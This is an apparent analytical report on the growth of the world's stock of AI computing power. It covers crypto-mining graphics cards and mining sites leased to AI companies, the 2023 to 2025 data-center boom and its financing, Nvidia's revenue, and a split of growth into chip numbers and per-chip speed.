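### If additions stopped growing

If yearly additions stayed flat, the stock would still grow, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. The table starts from the 53 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 and compares three cases, ignoring retirements. In the middle case, spending on chips stays flat but each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, roughly the long-run improvement that Epoch AI uses.

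| End of year | Additions grow 2.5× a year | Flat spending, better chips | Flat additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 137 million (2.6×) | 97 million (1.8×) | 87 million (1.6×) |
| 2028 | 345 million (2.5×) | 153 million (1.6×) | 120 million (1.4×) |
| 2029 | 866 million (2.5×) | 226 million (1.5×) | 153 million (1.3×) |

If yearly additions stayed flat, the stock would still nearly triple by the end of 2029, but this would take three years, compared with one year in 2025. In the middle case, the stock would more than quadruple over the same period, so a freeze in spending would slow growth much less than a freeze in computing power sold.

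Retirements hardly matter while additions are growing fast, but they would eventually stop the stock from growing if additions stayed flat. With a lifetime of five years, the stock would level off at about 167 million H100e (five years of additions at 33 million a year) at the end of 2030, because the world would then retire as much computing power each year as it added.

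## Cryptocurrency mining before and beside AI

Epoch AI's estimates of the stock exclude gaming graphics cards. In May 2022, roughly 20 million of these cards were mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Their combined theoretical speed was of the same order of magnitude as that of all Nvidia's AI chips then in use. But most could not have done large-scale AI work, and few moved to it after Ethereum ended mining that September. Miners have since contributed to AI mainly by leasing out sites with electricity, which has probably added no more than a few percent to the stock's growth.

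### Why Ethereum ran on graphics cards and Bitcoin did not

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin pay miners to add batches of transactions to a shared record. To add a batch, a miner's computer has to find a number that gives a result below a set target when it is combined with the batch and run through a scrambling function called a hash. The only way to find such a number is to keep guessing. A machine's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second.

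Bitcoin's hash function is a sequence of simple additions, rotations and logical operations. For each of these, a graphics chip must fetch an instruction, read the data and write back the result, which takes far more time and energy than the operation itself. A custom chip has the whole sequence wired in, which makes it about 1,000 times as efficient, according to *EIP-1057*, a proposal for a new Ethereum mining function. Bitcoin miners therefore use chips that can only hash.

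Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary hardware, so they made memory the bottleneck. The Ethereum Foundation's specification of the mining function, *ethereum.ethash*, requires miners to hash together different pieces of a large dataset for each guess. By 2022 the dataset was about 5 gigabytes, far too large to fit on the chip, so the chip had to keep reading from the memory beside it. A custom chip can't avoid those reads, and *EIP-1057* puts its advantage over ordinary hardware at only about twofold.

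Each guess takes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes. The AMD RX 590, a gaming card from 2018, can read 256 gigabytes a second, enough for at most 31 million guesses a second. *Green NFTs* (Marro and Donno, 2022) gives its actual hash rate as 27.3 million a second (27.3 MH/s), almost 90% of the limit set by its memory. Nvidia's RTX 3090, from 2020, has about 20 times the RX 590's peak 16-bit arithmetic speed but only about four times its hash rate, because its memory is about four times as fast.

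Bitcoin and Ethereum are useful test cases for what counts as AI compute. The measure is what a chip could do if its owner switched it to AI, since the stock includes AI chips that sit idle. A Bitcoin chip has no circuits for multiplying arrays of numbers, so it adds zero FLOP/s to the stock however much electricity it uses. Ethereum's graphics cards could run neural networks, so the case for leaving them out depends on how well they could do it.

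### The Ethereum network in H100-equivalents

Ethereum's hash rate peaked on 13 May 2022 at about 1,127 trillion guesses a second, according to Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart*. McDonald's *Ethereum Emissions* (2021, updated in 2022) estimates Ethereum's electricity use from more than 500 benchmarks of mining hardware and thousands of user reports. The median card in those reports drew 109 watts, and by 2022 typical hardware made 0.48 million guesses a second per watt. A typical card therefore made about 52 million guesses a second, so the peak hash rate was equivalent to about 21.5 million cards.

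McDonald also checked the efficiency figure against the cards that miners reported when they connected to Nanopool, a service that combines the work of many small miners. Those cards averaged only 0.38 MH/s per watt, which would mean 27 million cards. Hardware prices suggest that a total between 20 and 30 million is about right. Bitpro, a dealer in used graphics cards, estimated that miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in total, or about $700 per card for 21.5 million cards. Marro and Donno found that the RX 590 sold for $450 to $850 during the shortage.

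The number of graphics cards could be much lower, mainly because custom chips may have done some of the mining. *EIP-1057* suggested that these chips might supply as much as 40% of Ethereum's hash rate, which would leave about 13 million graphics cards. That share looks too high for 2022. McDonald treats custom chips as an exception, and *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) says that their use on Ethereum was not prominent.

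Converting the cards to FLOP/s is harder, because hash rate depends on memory and is a poor measure of arithmetic speed. The table shows the network's total FLOP/s at its peak if every card had been one of two models. The speeds are the manufacturers' figures for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Card | Hash rate | Cards needed | Peak speed per card (FLOP/s) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 590 | 27 MH/s | 41 million | 7 × 10¹² | 0.3 million |
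| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 106 MH/s | 11 million | 142 × 10¹² | 1.5 million |

The real network used a mixture of graphics cards. Statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines, show that in November 2021 about 45% of the cards running it were AMD's. A third of those were the RX 580, a close relative of the RX 590. Of the Nvidia cards, 17% were the RTX 3070, which has the same kind of fast matrix circuits as the 3090. The network's total compute was therefore probably well inside the range of 0.3 to 1.5 million H100e.

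Judging by the totals for the ends of 2021 and 2022, Nvidia's AI chips in use came to about 0.5 million H100e in May 2022. Ethereum's cards therefore had between 0.6 and 3 times as much peak computing power. The upper end is generous because Nvidia's gaming cards run their matrix circuits at half speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. This would cut the upper estimate from 1.5 million H100e to about 0.75 million.

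### Why most of the cards could not do large-scale AI

Peak speed overstates what these cards could do, mainly because they had little memory. The RTX 3070 has 8 gigabytes, a tenth of the H100's 80. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on two H100s but would need at least 18 RTX 3070s. Training needs several times more memory, since the chips must also store corrections to each parameter.

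Splitting an AI model across many cards works only if the cards can exchange data quickly. Miners didn't need fast connections, because each mining card works independently and sends back a result only when it finds one. They commonly plugged each card into the slowest kind of slot, which carries about 1 gigabyte a second, while H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second. If a model had been split across many mining cards, they would therefore have been idle most of the time, waiting for data from one another.

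The cards were also scattered. McDonald estimates that about three-quarters of the hash rate came from machines with around six cards each, and many of those machines were in homes. Most gaming cards lack the error-correcting memory of data-center chips, which matters in training runs that last weeks. Nvidia's licence also made it harder to gather such cards in one place. Since late 2017, it has barred the use of the company's gaming-card software in data centers, except for blockchain work.

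Some cards were good enough for smaller jobs, such as generating images or running small models. Bitpro estimated that 5% to 15% of miners' graphics cards could switch to AI and related work, according to Bloomberg News' *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). That is 1 to 3 million of the 21.5 million cards. If all of them had been as fast as an RTX 3090, they would have equaled 0.15 to 0.46 million H100e. That would have been a substantial addition in 2022, but even the top of the range is about 2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

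Leaving mining cards out of the stock is therefore reasonable, though more debatable for 2022 than for any later year. Including the usable ones would raise the 2022 starting point and make growth since then look somewhat slower.

### Competition for graphics cards

Miners have twice bought enough graphics cards to distort the market. The first time was in 2017 and early 2018, when cryptocurrency prices soared and Nvidia's gaming revenue rose with them. In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that two of Nvidia's quarterly reports for its 2018 fiscal year had failed to tell investors how much of that growth came from mining. Investors needed to know because mining demand could vanish as quickly as it had appeared. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

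The second boom was larger. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all graphics processors made between October 2020 and March 2022. Nvidia responded in 2021 by selling cards meant only for mining, which have no video output, and by slowing down mining on many of its new gaming cards. The mining cards brought in $526 million. McDonald calculates that this would buy enough cards to make 28 trillion guesses a second, at the price per unit of hash rate that the mining company Hut 8 paid for its cards. This is only about 2.5% of the network's peak, so the great majority of miners' cards must have come from elsewhere, mostly the gaming market.

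Students and small research groups that trained models on gaming cards had to pay the same inflated prices. Large AI developers probably lost less, because they mostly bought data-center chips. During the second boom, Samsung made Nvidia's gaming chips of that generation, while TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's data-center chip.

Mining also had little effect on the measured growth of the stock, because the data-center revenue behind Epoch AI's estimate excludes gaming cards. Bloomberg News reported that only a few miners bought more expensive chips than they needed when cheaper ones ran out. Some of those sales may have counted as data-center revenue.

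### What happened to the cards after September 2022

On 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum began choosing who adds transactions according to how much of the currency they have deposited. Its miners immediately lost their income from Ethereum. Other currencies that graphics cards could mine paid just over $1 million a day combined, against about $20 million for Ethereum, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022). Ethan Vera of Luxor, a mining services company, predicted that only about 100 trillion guesses a second of Ethereum's mining capacity would move to those currencies and that around 90% of the network's cards would have no use in mining.

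Vera was about right. Kiffer and colleagues tracked the hash rates of the other currencies and used benchmarks of 12 popular cards to convert them to Ethereum equivalents. At the peak, just after the Merge, at least 41% of Ethereum's hash rate had moved to these currencies. By March 2023 that share had fallen to about 12%, equivalent to roughly 2 million typical cards, and the income from a given amount of computation had fallen by 88%. Some of the remaining miners were betting on higher prices, and others used the heat to warm their homes.

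Nobody seems to have tracked where the other cards went. Falling resale prices suggest that many miners sold theirs before the Merge, probably mostly to gamers. Some owners rented their cards out through online marketplaces.

The few companies that moved cards to AI did so on a small scale. In August 2022, Hut 8 installed 180 Nvidia chips that could switch from mining to AI, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. McDonald estimates that the company had bought 20,000 to 60,000 mining cards the year before. Hut 8's computing services, whose customers included AI companies, earned $16.9 million in 2022. Another miner, Hive, hoped to increase its revenue from such services tenfold to $10 million by 2024.

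### From mining company to AI cloud

CoreWeave made the most successful move from mining to AI. It began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner named Atlantic Crypto and started renting out its graphics chips in 2019, after cryptocurrency prices crashed. Mining still brought in $9.7 million of its $15.8 million revenue in 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). Revenue then rose to $229 million in 2023, $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025.

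New chips made CoreWeave's growth possible. The company spent about $100 million on H100s in 2022, more than six times its revenue that year, and later borrowed billions to buy more. It had about 250,000 graphics chips by early 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, they made up roughly 4% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2024. Mining had given CoreWeave experience running large numbers of graphics chips, and perhaps a head start with Nvidia, but its old mining cards could have supplied only a tiny part of this capacity.

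### Bitcoin miners as landlords

Bitcoin miners' large sites became valuable to AI companies because they were already connected to the electricity grid, and power can limit how fast companies build data centers. AI companies could not use the miners' chips. In June 2024 the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific, which had gone bankrupt in 2022, agreed to provide CoreWeave with 200 megawatts for 12 years. By February 2025 they had expanded the deal to about 590 megawatts at six sites, worth $10.2 billion over its term.

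Other miners followed, including TeraWulf and Galaxy, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025). Core Scientific's shareholders rejected CoreWeave's acquisition in October 2025, but the leasing continued. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease of about 200 megawatts to an unnamed developer of advanced AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*. CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) reports that this brought the total value of the company's AI leases to about $35.4 billion.

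The new Hut 8 lease pays about $2 million a year per megawatt, compared with $1.4 million in the Core Scientific deal. The higher price may reflect a greater shortage of power or a different split of building costs between landlord and tenant.

*Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue*, a model by the investment firm VanEck of the whole industry's conversion, assumes that turning a mining site into an AI data center costs $7.5 million per megawatt, near the top of Core Scientific's own range of $5 to $8 million. In the model, the chips add nearly $18 million per megawatt, for about 550 H100s at $32,500 each.

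Leased power also takes time to start running chips. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had contracts for about 1.3 gigawatts but just over 360 megawatts in operation, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). Cipher Digital, a miner with a $9.1 billion AI contract, received its first lease revenue only in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Hut 8's new site already has its grid connection, but the company doesn't expect to finish the site until the second quarter of 2027.

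### How much miners' sites added

No reliable total exists for the power that miners have leased to AI companies, but the published contracts allow a rough estimate. Core Scientific's deal covers 590 megawatts. If Hut 8's other leases and Cipher's contract cost as much per megawatt as Hut 8's newest lease, the three companies have leased about 1.8 gigawatts. If those deals cost as little per megawatt as Core Scientific's, the total is about 2.9 gigawatts. With Nvidia's B200 chips, 1.8 to 2.9 gigawatts would be enough for roughly 2 to 3 million H100e.

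The three companies' sites are opening over several years, but even if all of them had opened in 2026, they would have housed only 6% to 9% of the roughly 33 million H100e added this year. Leases by other miners would raise the share, but it would probably still be small. VanEck's model of an industry-wide conversion covers about 3.1 gigawatts, while forecasts of new data-center capacity in 2027 range from 25 to 50 gigawatts.

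The effect on the growth rate is smaller still. If miners' sites accounted for 1 million of the H100e added in 2026, the stock would grow 2.60× this year without them instead of 2.65×, assuming the chips could not have been installed elsewhere. Most buyers probably would have found another place for them after some delay, so the sites affect how soon chips start running more than how many Nvidia and its competitors sell.

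## The data-center boom of 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies multiplied their spending on AI data centers. People often call this boom a step change, which can mean either a lasting rise in the growth rate of additions to the stock of compute or a one-time jump, after which additions grow at their old rate from a higher base. On a logarithmic chart of additions, a lasting rise in the growth rate makes the line steeper, while a one-time jump shifts it upwards. The boom could also be neither, if it only made up for an earlier lull.

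The evidence best fits a one-time jump in additions to the stock of AI compute. Additions rose well above their trend in 2023, partly making up for a flat 2022, and have since grown at about the same rate as before the boom. They have become harder to pay for, because the big cloud companies' spending on buildings and equipment has grown about 70% a year since 2023, three times as fast as their cash flow.

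### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so its fiscal 2024 is nearly the same as calendar 2023. The table uses the revenue figures that Epoch AI collected from the company's reports.

| Period | Compute revenue | Data-center revenue | Growth of data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $11.3 billion | $15.0 billion | |
| Fiscal 2024 | $38.9 billion | $47.5 billion | 3.2× |
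| Fiscal 2025 | $102.3 billion | $115.3 billion | 2.4× |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters | $111.0 billion | $131.4 billion | about 1.6× |

The last growth figure compares those three quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. Growth fell from 3.2× to 1.6× in two years, as it would after a one-time jump, but then sped up again. For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier and almost as much as in all of fiscal 2025.

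The surge in 2023 came mostly from higher spending rather than better chips. Nvidia's compute revenue grew 3.4× in fiscal 2024, while the computing power it sold grew about 4.1× in calendar 2023, so each dollar bought only about 20% more computing power than the year before. Chip prices imply a similar gain per dollar, since an H100 was about three times as fast as an A100, the previous generation's main chip, but cost about two and a half times as much.

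### Why one series shows no surge in 2023

Epoch AI's two estimates for Nvidia differ on when the surge came. In the older one, the stock of chips in use grew only 1.7× in 2023, while in the newer one, which counts chips sold, quarterly sales rose almost sixfold that year. The table below shows both as computing power added per year, in millions of H100e. The first column comes from Epoch AI's quarterly stock figures, and the other two come from the sales data.

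| Year | Added to chips in use | Chips sold | Chips sold, counted one quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.52 | 0.27 | no data |
| 2023 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The older series therefore has a surge too, but in 2024, when additions more than quadrupled.

The two series differ mainly because the older estimate counts chips three months after their sale. Nvidia made about 40% of its 2023 sales in the last quarter, and the lag moves those chips into 2024. When both series use this lag, they agree for 2024 and most of the gap for 2023 disappears.

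Nearly all of the remaining 2023 gap is in Hopper chips. The older series adds about 0.46 million H100e of Hopper chips that year, while the delayed sales data add 0.60 million. The assumed mix of chips may explain the difference. If the unknown clusters had more H100s than the known ones, or if early H100 clusters took longer than three months to open, the older estimate would assign too much revenue to older chips. Assuming too high a price for the H100 would also make its count of Hopper chips too low.

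The two series differ most for 2022. The older one has almost twice as much new computing power for that year, probably because its low A100 price leads to an overcount of chips.

Companies bought most of the chips from 2023 onwards, but much of the new computing power became available only in 2024, so both years are useful dates for the surge.

### A higher level or a faster trend

There is little evidence that the surge caused a lasting rise in the growth rate. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, while yearly additions in the older series grew about 2.6× a year from 2019 to 2021. If those figures are right, additions are growing no faster now than before the boom.

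The size of the jump depends on the starting point. Nvidia sold 0.08 million H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 0.45 million a year later. Trend growth of 2.5× a year would have brought sales to 0.19 million, so by this measure the boom put Nvidia almost a year ahead of its trend. But quarterly sales had hardly grown during 2022, staying between 0.07 and 0.08 million H100e. Measured from the spring of 2022, sales at the end of 2023 were about 1.6 times the trend, or six months ahead. Nearly half of the apparent jump therefore made up for the lack of growth in 2022.

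Over a longer period, the jump almost disappears. Nvidia's yearly additions grew from about 0.2 million H100e in 2021 to 3.3 million in 2024, or 2.6× a year, the same rate as from 2019 to 2021. This calculation joins the two series, and its weak point is the 2021 figure. If the older series counted twice as many chips as Nvidia sold that year, growth was only about 1.9× a year before 2021 and 3.2× a year after it, which would be a lasting rise. The records from before 2022 are too poor to rule this out, though the error was probably less than twofold.

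### Demand after ChatGPT and the limits on supply

Epoch AI links the surge of 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and, in March 2023, of the more capable GPT-4. Companies wanted chips to train competing models and to serve a fast-growing number of users. Nvidia already had a new chip to sell, the H100, which it had started shipping by October 2022.

Supply then limited how fast the stock of AI compute could grow. An H100 consists of a processor and several stacks of fast memory, mounted side by side on a thin piece of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors, also does most of this assembly, which is called advanced packaging. It did not have enough packaging equipment to meet demand. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that packaging was the bottleneck and that the shortage would last about a year and a half.

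The sales data fit this account. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022, 151,000 in the second quarter of 2023, 422,000 in the last quarter of that year and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Sales rose every quarter between those dates, while the estimated average price fell only from about $31,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. One would expect this pattern if customers were buying almost everything Nvidia could deliver.

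Memory has since become a more serious limit. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, its successor the H200 has 141, and the B300 has roughly 100 more than the B200 it replaced. Demand for memory therefore grows faster than the number of chips. Three companies make most of the world's memory, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect the shortage to give them unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

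Most of the chips went to five large cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The boom therefore depended heavily on how much these five companies were willing to spend.

### The largest data centers

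The record for computing power at a single site has grown about as fast as the world's stock. Epoch AI tracks the record from August 2024, when the boom began to produce data centers on a new scale. The table lists some of the record holders, and its last three entries are projections.

| Date | Site | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI (now SpaceXAI), Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
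| February 2025 | Colossus 1, expanded | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, expanded | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

A line fitted to the records up to May 2026 gives growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few records, most sites' computing power is estimated, and the dates can be off by several months. When the researchers varied the data at random within those errors, growth ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. That range includes the 2.5× a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for the leading machines from 2019 to 2025, so the largest sites also provide no clear evidence of a faster trend.

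Colossus 1 held about 2% of all the AI computing power sold by September 2024. Two years later, Colossus 2 held between 2% and 3% of the total sold by then, if it reached its projected size. Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, more slowly than its computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt.

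The size of the largest data center also grows in bursts. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects several giant projects to open and the largest site to return to the trend. This pause need not slow the growth of the total stock, since companies can spread their chips over more sites.

### From cash to borrowed money

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the boom mostly with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online retail. In 2023, according to Jefferies, they spent 41% of their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, on capital investment. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave had to borrow from the start.

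From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the five companies' combined capital spending grew about 70% a year and their combined operating cash flow about 23%, according to exponential curves Epoch AI fitted to their quarterly accounts. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date moves by about a quarter in either direction, depending on where the fit starts and whether it corrects for seasonal swings. The same trends imply that spending was about 38% of cash flow three years before the crossover, close to the Jefferies figure for 2023.

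The crossover comes at different times for different companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in and that Amazon was about to. If trends continued, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

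A profitable company can have negative free cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years of its use, while the company pays for it up front. All five companies remained profitable, and their profits were growing.

Forecasts of capital spending have repeatedly been too low. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) reported that analysts in December 2025 widely expected the five to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. By July the consensus was about $730 billion, roughly 65% more than in 2025.

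To keep up, the five companies had raised $255 billion from investors in 2026 by June of that year, by selling shares and bonds. That was more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reported that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. FactSet (2026) also points to large leasing deals, in which another company pays for the building or the chips and the hyperscaler pays rent. Epoch AI's figures leave out most of this leasing, because a lease involves little cash at signing.

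### Whether spending can keep growing at this pace

The case against rests on the gap between spending and income. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that the revenues of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while their capital spending grew 60%. It expected revenue to grow 15.5% and capital spending 80% in 2026. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) estimates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital spending. It cites a calculation by David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, compared with the $50 to $100 billion it earns.

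Dubach's 15% probably makes the problem look worse than it is. It compares one year's revenue with one year's investment, but the chips will earn money for several years. AI revenue is also growing faster than spending. Annualized revenue at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But spending is so far ahead of revenue that this growth has to continue for some time.

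The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The estimate includes data-center construction, networking equipment, and purchases of computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. It is approximate, since it may include some ordinary office computing. If this investment grew 70% a year while the economy grew 5% in dollar terms, its share would reach about 6% of GDP in early 2029 and almost 10% a year later. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, but this arithmetic does not rule out two more years at that rate.

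Lenders have so far been willing to finance infrastructure that AI companies cannot pay for themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Anthropic did not have that money, but other firms have since arranged nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips that it will use.

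Most of it, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for this purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

The other $4.5 billion is not guaranteed, and its holders are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. On a five-year loan repaid in equal installments, paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% raises the yearly payment by only about 8%.

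A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Former or current cryptocurrency miners are developing three of the five sites.

These deals show that lenders will finance an AI company well beyond its current income, at least when a richer company shares the risk. It is less clear whether this method can grow with the industry. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take up to $700 billion of debt at the same cost per gigawatt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it could owe more than $500 billion, compared with AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in a recent quarter. Lenders would therefore have to accept much more of the risk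 themselves. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because a collapse in AI demand would cut Broadcom's sales just as its guarantees came due.

Financing is unlikely to stop the growth of the stock of AI compute in 2027 but could slow it considerably in 2028. In a rough projection where the five hyperscalers' spending and cash flow stay on Epoch AI's trends, starting from $730 billion of spending in 2026, they would need about $300 billion of outside money in 2027. They raised nearly that much in the first half of 2026. In 2028 they would need almost $1 trillion, which would be much harder to raise unless AI revenue had increased their cash flow by then.

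### Nvidia's latest quarter

Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 2026 show demand spreading beyond the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products, and all other customers, including specialized AI cloud companies, bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to the other customers grew 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, in line with the trend in their capital spending. More than half of Nvidia's growth therefore came from customers who mostly have less cash and depend more on lenders.

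Nvidia is making enough money to expand. Xinhua reported a net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, more than half of revenue. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. It spent about $29 billion on the products it sold in the quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at the current pace. Nvidia would probably not commit to this much unless it expected sales to keep growing fast.

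Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12%, but that quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, after total revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia has often beaten its forecasts, and it assumed no sales of data-center chips to China in this one.

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If each dollar buys 30% to 40% more computing power than the year before, Nvidia would sell 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computing power as in fiscal 2027, close to the industry's current growth rate.

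## Chip numbers and performance per chip

The stock of AI compute grows because companies install more chips and because newer chips are faster. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, the number of Nvidia's AI chips in use grew about 1.6× a year and their average speed about 1.4× a year, so the stock grew 2.3× a year. Speed then became the main source of growth in sales. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about as many chips as a year earlier, but they had nearly three times the computing power and cost customers about one and a half times as much.

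### Splitting growth into two factors

The stock is the number of chips multiplied by their average speed. Over any period, therefore:

growth factor of the stock = growth factor of the number of chips × growth factor of their average speed

Percentage increases are a poor way to show how much each of two multiplied factors contributes to growth. If the number of chips rises 62% in a year and their average speed rises 43%, the stock of compute rises 132% (1.62 × 1.43 = 2.32), but the two percentages add up to only 105%. The other 27 percentage points arise because the added chips are also faster, so they can't be attributed to either factor alone. This gap grows over longer periods. After four years at those rates, the number of chips is up about 590% and their speed about 320%, but the stock is up about 2,800%.

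Logarithms solve this by turning the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2.32 is 0.84, which is the sum of the logarithms of 1.62 (0.48) and 1.43 (0.36). The number of chips therefore accounts for 0.48 ÷ 0.84, or 57%, of the growth, and performance per chip accounts for 43%. The shares are the same for yearly and four-year factors.

### Nvidia's chips from 2020 to 2024

Epoch AI's series for Nvidia gives the total computing power of each chip generation but not the number of chips. Dividing each total by the 16-bit speed of the generation's main chip gives an approximate count.

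| Generation (main chip) | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Total FLOP/s, end of 2020 | Chips, end of 2020 | Total FLOP/s, end of 2024 | Chips, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | 125 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.80 million | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.65 million |
| Ampere (A100) | 312 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.11 million | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.63 million |
| Hopper (H100) | 989 | | | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 3.03 million |
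| All three | | 1.34 × 10²⁰ | 0.91 million | 3.90 × 10²¹ | 6.31 million |

Dividing the totals by the number of chips gives an average speed of 147 trillion FLOP/s at the end of 2020 and 618 trillion four years later. The yearly factors are the fourth roots of the four-year ones:

| | Growth over four years | Growth per year | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6.9× | 1.62× | 57% |
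| Average speed | 4.2× | 1.43× | 43% |
| Stock | 29× | 2.32× | 100% |

The split between growth in chip numbers and growth in speed per chip is less certain than the total growth, because slow chips add a lot to the count but little to the computing power. The table leaves out the Pascal generation, which had less than 2% of the computing power in 2020. But at about 21 trillion FLOP/s each, its chips would number roughly 100,000, a tenth of the chips in use. Including them changes the yearly growth factors to 1.59× for numbers and 1.46× for speed.

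Errors in the later counts matter about as much. The series probably includes too many A100s, and halving the Ampere count for 2024 gives growth of 1.53× in chip numbers and 1.48× in speed per chip. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all Hopper chips are H100s, but Nvidia also sold about 640,000 of the much slower H20s to China in the first nine months of 2024. Adding those would raise growth in chip numbers to almost 1.7×. More chips probably contributed somewhat more than faster chips over these four years.

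### The largest AI supercomputers

The largest single systems show a similar pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fits trends to 57 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. Their computing power grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips per system grew 1.6× a year (90% interval 1.5 to 1.8), and the speed per chip also grew 1.6× a year (1.5 to 1.7).

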